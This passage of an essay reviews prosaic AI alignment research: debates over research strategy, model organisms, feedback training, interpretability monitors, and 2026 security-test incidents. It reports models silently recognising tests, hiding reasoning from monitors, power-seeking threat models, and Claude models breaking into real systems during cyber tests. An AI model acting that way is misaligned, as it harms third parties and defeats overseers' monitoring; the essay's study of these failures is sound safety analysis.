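Whether this is a loss depends on how much the easier results are worth. If all 100 had worked on the central problem, they would have produced 10 results in the first two years, compared with 60 on the easier problem. The easier problem is therefore the better choice if each of its results is worth more than a sixth of a central result. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, an easier result could be worth close to nothing. A long list of publications can't settle the question, because we would also expect a long list if Wentworth's explanation is right.

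There are some good replies to this. When Jones brought up the drunkard searching under the streetlight, a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* answered that people should spend some time searching in the dark but a lot of time building better streetlights and flashlights. Easy experiments can produce the tools for harder ones. Cotra had told Hubinger that experimental work was a "strong baseline to beat", and that someone who thought they had a special insight should pursue it for at least a couple of years and go back to experiments if it went badly. Theory has not done well by that standard so far, since, by one employee's account, MIRI's large push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing.

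By 2025 Hubinger, who was leading a team at Anthropic, agreed with part of Wentworth's diagnosis. He wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", but that researchers had met only the easy versions of the problems. People could still check a model's work by reading it, so they hadn't yet had to supervise a system whose work they couldn't follow. He considered three ways training might give a model bad goals, and at the beginning of 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

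| How the bad goals arise | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce them | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a malign character that the model can already imitate | 10–15% | This has happened, but only in forms that were easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks, such as running a company, rewards gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because there had been little such training |

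The malign characters were easy to detect because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in full. Hubinger expected more capable models to hide it better.

Unlike Wentworth, Hubinger thinks experiments can reach the hard versions. Researchers can train a model to misbehave on purpose and then test whether their methods find and fix the problem. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that such models are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other easily studied species used in biology. Hubinger wanted to build some that had learned, through long tasks, to seek power, before companies produced one by accident. This approach lets researchers work on a central problem and still get regular results, which Wentworth's selection argument makes seem so unlikely. But it helps only if models trained to misbehave resemble those that come to misbehave by accident.

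### Betting on the technology of the day

Jeremy Gillen changed his mind in the other direction. When he finished his time at MATS, the training programme, he believed that a language model merely simulates the people who wrote its training text and has no goals of its own. He thought a small amount of further training would not change this much, so the sensible plan was to turn language models into extremely capable assistants. He said so in a public presentation to people learning about alignment. He later decided this was wrong, and attributed the mistake to ideas that were popular at the time and to trying too hard to update on the best current technology.

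He had been right about the models he could see, but had assumed that much more useful ones would be safe for the same reason. A system that does original research has to get past obstacles that nobody foresaw. To do that, it must choose actions based on what they will lead to, and Gillen thought this already involved having goals. The models of the time were safe because they lacked an ability that a good researcher needs.

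One commenter replied that a system can have the ability to pursue goals without pursuing one goal in every situation. Gillen thought such a system would tend to become more consistent, just as a person who refuses free money every Tuesday will be annoyed about it on Wednesday and try to change.

Another commenter argued that automated researchers would not need to be superhuman, because there could be so many of them. One forecast for 2030 had a developer using AI to do 1.8 million years of human work in 2.4 months. Gillen doubted that this would help much with an instruction as vague as "solve alignment properly". He expected the developer to grow impatient with the results and build a smarter model. Hubinger thought automating alignment research was a very good plan, but that people still had to work on the hard problems themselves, if only to know what to automate and whether it was going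 well.

Gillen's experience shows that people who take up prosaic work can draw false conclusions from it about future systems and teach those conclusions to newcomers. The earlier arithmetic doesn't include this harm.

One commenter wondered whether a safety group that bet on the AI designs of 2010 would have achieved more than MIRI. Such a group would have faced the same risk over a longer period. In 2010 the best image-recognition programs relied on features designed by hand. Two years later a neural network, AlexNet, easily beat them. Most of what the group had learned about making the older programs safe would quickly have become useless.

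If a group had spent 2010 collecting people's judgements about right and wrong, deep-learning researchers might have been able to use them later, because a set of examples doesn't depend on the method that learns from it. ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures on which AlexNet succeeded, was older than AlexNet. The group's staff and funding could also have moved to deep learning.

It could also have failed in ways that did lasting damage. It might have been too rigid to change, while using up the support that a better group needed. Its account of the alignment problem might have been less clear than MIRI's, so that more people worked on the wrong questions. The commenter's worst case was a hostile takeover, like the one in nanotechnology. Eric Drexler founded that field, but once a lot of money arrived, academics and industry representatives pushed him out and spent it on ordinary materials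 science under the same name.

Betting on large language models after GPT-3 has turned out much better than betting on the designs of 2010 would have. These models are still at the centre of AI in 2026, so experience with GPT-3 did not become obsolete. The comparison with nanotechnology is less reassuring, because many of the people now counted as working on prosaic alignment train commercial products.

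### Training on feedback

Human feedback is the clearest success of prosaic alignment. In 2020 OpenAI used people's comparisons of summaries to train a language model to summarize better. Yudkowsky and Hubinger praised this experiment in their comments on Cotra's draft. Yudkowsky wrote that if Open Philanthropy turned down an equally good proposal, he would look for other funders or perhaps have MIRI pay for it.

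Cotra noticed that the trained model was also much more useful than raw GPT-3, even though the researchers had left out many things a real product would need. It now used its abilities to help the user instead of treating each prompt as "an improv game". Alignment usually means making a model try to do what people want, which is also what customers pay for. OpenAI later used the same kind of training to make ChatGPT.

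It is hard to credit alignment researchers with the whole benefit, since companies would have wanted more helpful models anyway. But according to Cotra, Christiano got OpenAI to start working on human feedback. If the method arrived sooner because of him, the products that use it probably did too. ChatGPT did more than any essay to convince companies that scaling was worth the money, so this part of prosaic alignment may have sped up AI far more than the writing that sent people to work on it.

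The method also depends on people being able to judge the answers. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that companies still relied heavily on human review to align their models, and that this would stop working once the output became too sophisticated or a model became good enough at pretending. Christiano described this problem in 2016, and feedback training has made models pleasant and useful without solving it.

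### Looking inside the models

Interpretability came closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to translate a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, into ordinary sentences. The method uses two other language models. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

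Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to look for hidden problems. They found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but did not mention this in its output. This matters because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

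Simpler tools also work to some extent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a program trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so they would have looked successful to someone who checked only the model's answers.

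None of this fully explains how a large model works, which was the original goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained that Google DeepMind's team had given up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer networks in favour of more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, from seeking a complete account of the mechanisms to doing research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The complete account had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already basing some of its monitors on this translation method, though they were not reliable enough to be the main defence.

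Anthropic also had a pressing reason to want such monitors. The usual way to catch a misbehaving model is to read its output and written reasoning, but the reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A year earlier, Hubinger had said the known failures were easy partly because the models wrote everything down, so the period of easy failures may be ending.

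Yudkowsky told Cotra that some idea of what a system was thinking would at least provide "a couple of warning lights". He expected these to fail once a system was smart enough to conceal its thoughts, and thought competition might lead people to ignore them before then. The tools of 2026 are good enough to count as warning lights, which is progress since GPT-3, when researchers had almost nothing of the kind for language models. We don't know how long these tools will keep working as models become more capable.

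### How safe are the resulting models?

In 2026 several of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions in security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The British institute running the test had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

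Four other incidents came from tests by a different evaluator. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other people's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such cases. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

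Few organisations could have searched on that scale without AI, so the result was useful for monitoring. But the search found the break-ins only after they had happened. It also found failures that people can recognise in a transcript, and a search like this gives little evidence about misbehaviour that a model conceals well.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely. It based this partly on its alignment tests and on experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, both of which are prosaic work. It was less sure of its safeguards, which it thought only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

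The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly credited the models' limited capabilities rather than their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

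The reviewers worked fairly quickly and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic did not ask for any redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Since Anthropic had strong reasons to want a better verdict, theirs is fairly strong evidence that prosaic alignment had not yet made advanced models safe. As models become more capable, their limitations will stop protecting people, so alignment methods would have to improve faster than they have since GPT-3 just to keep the risk at its 2026 level.
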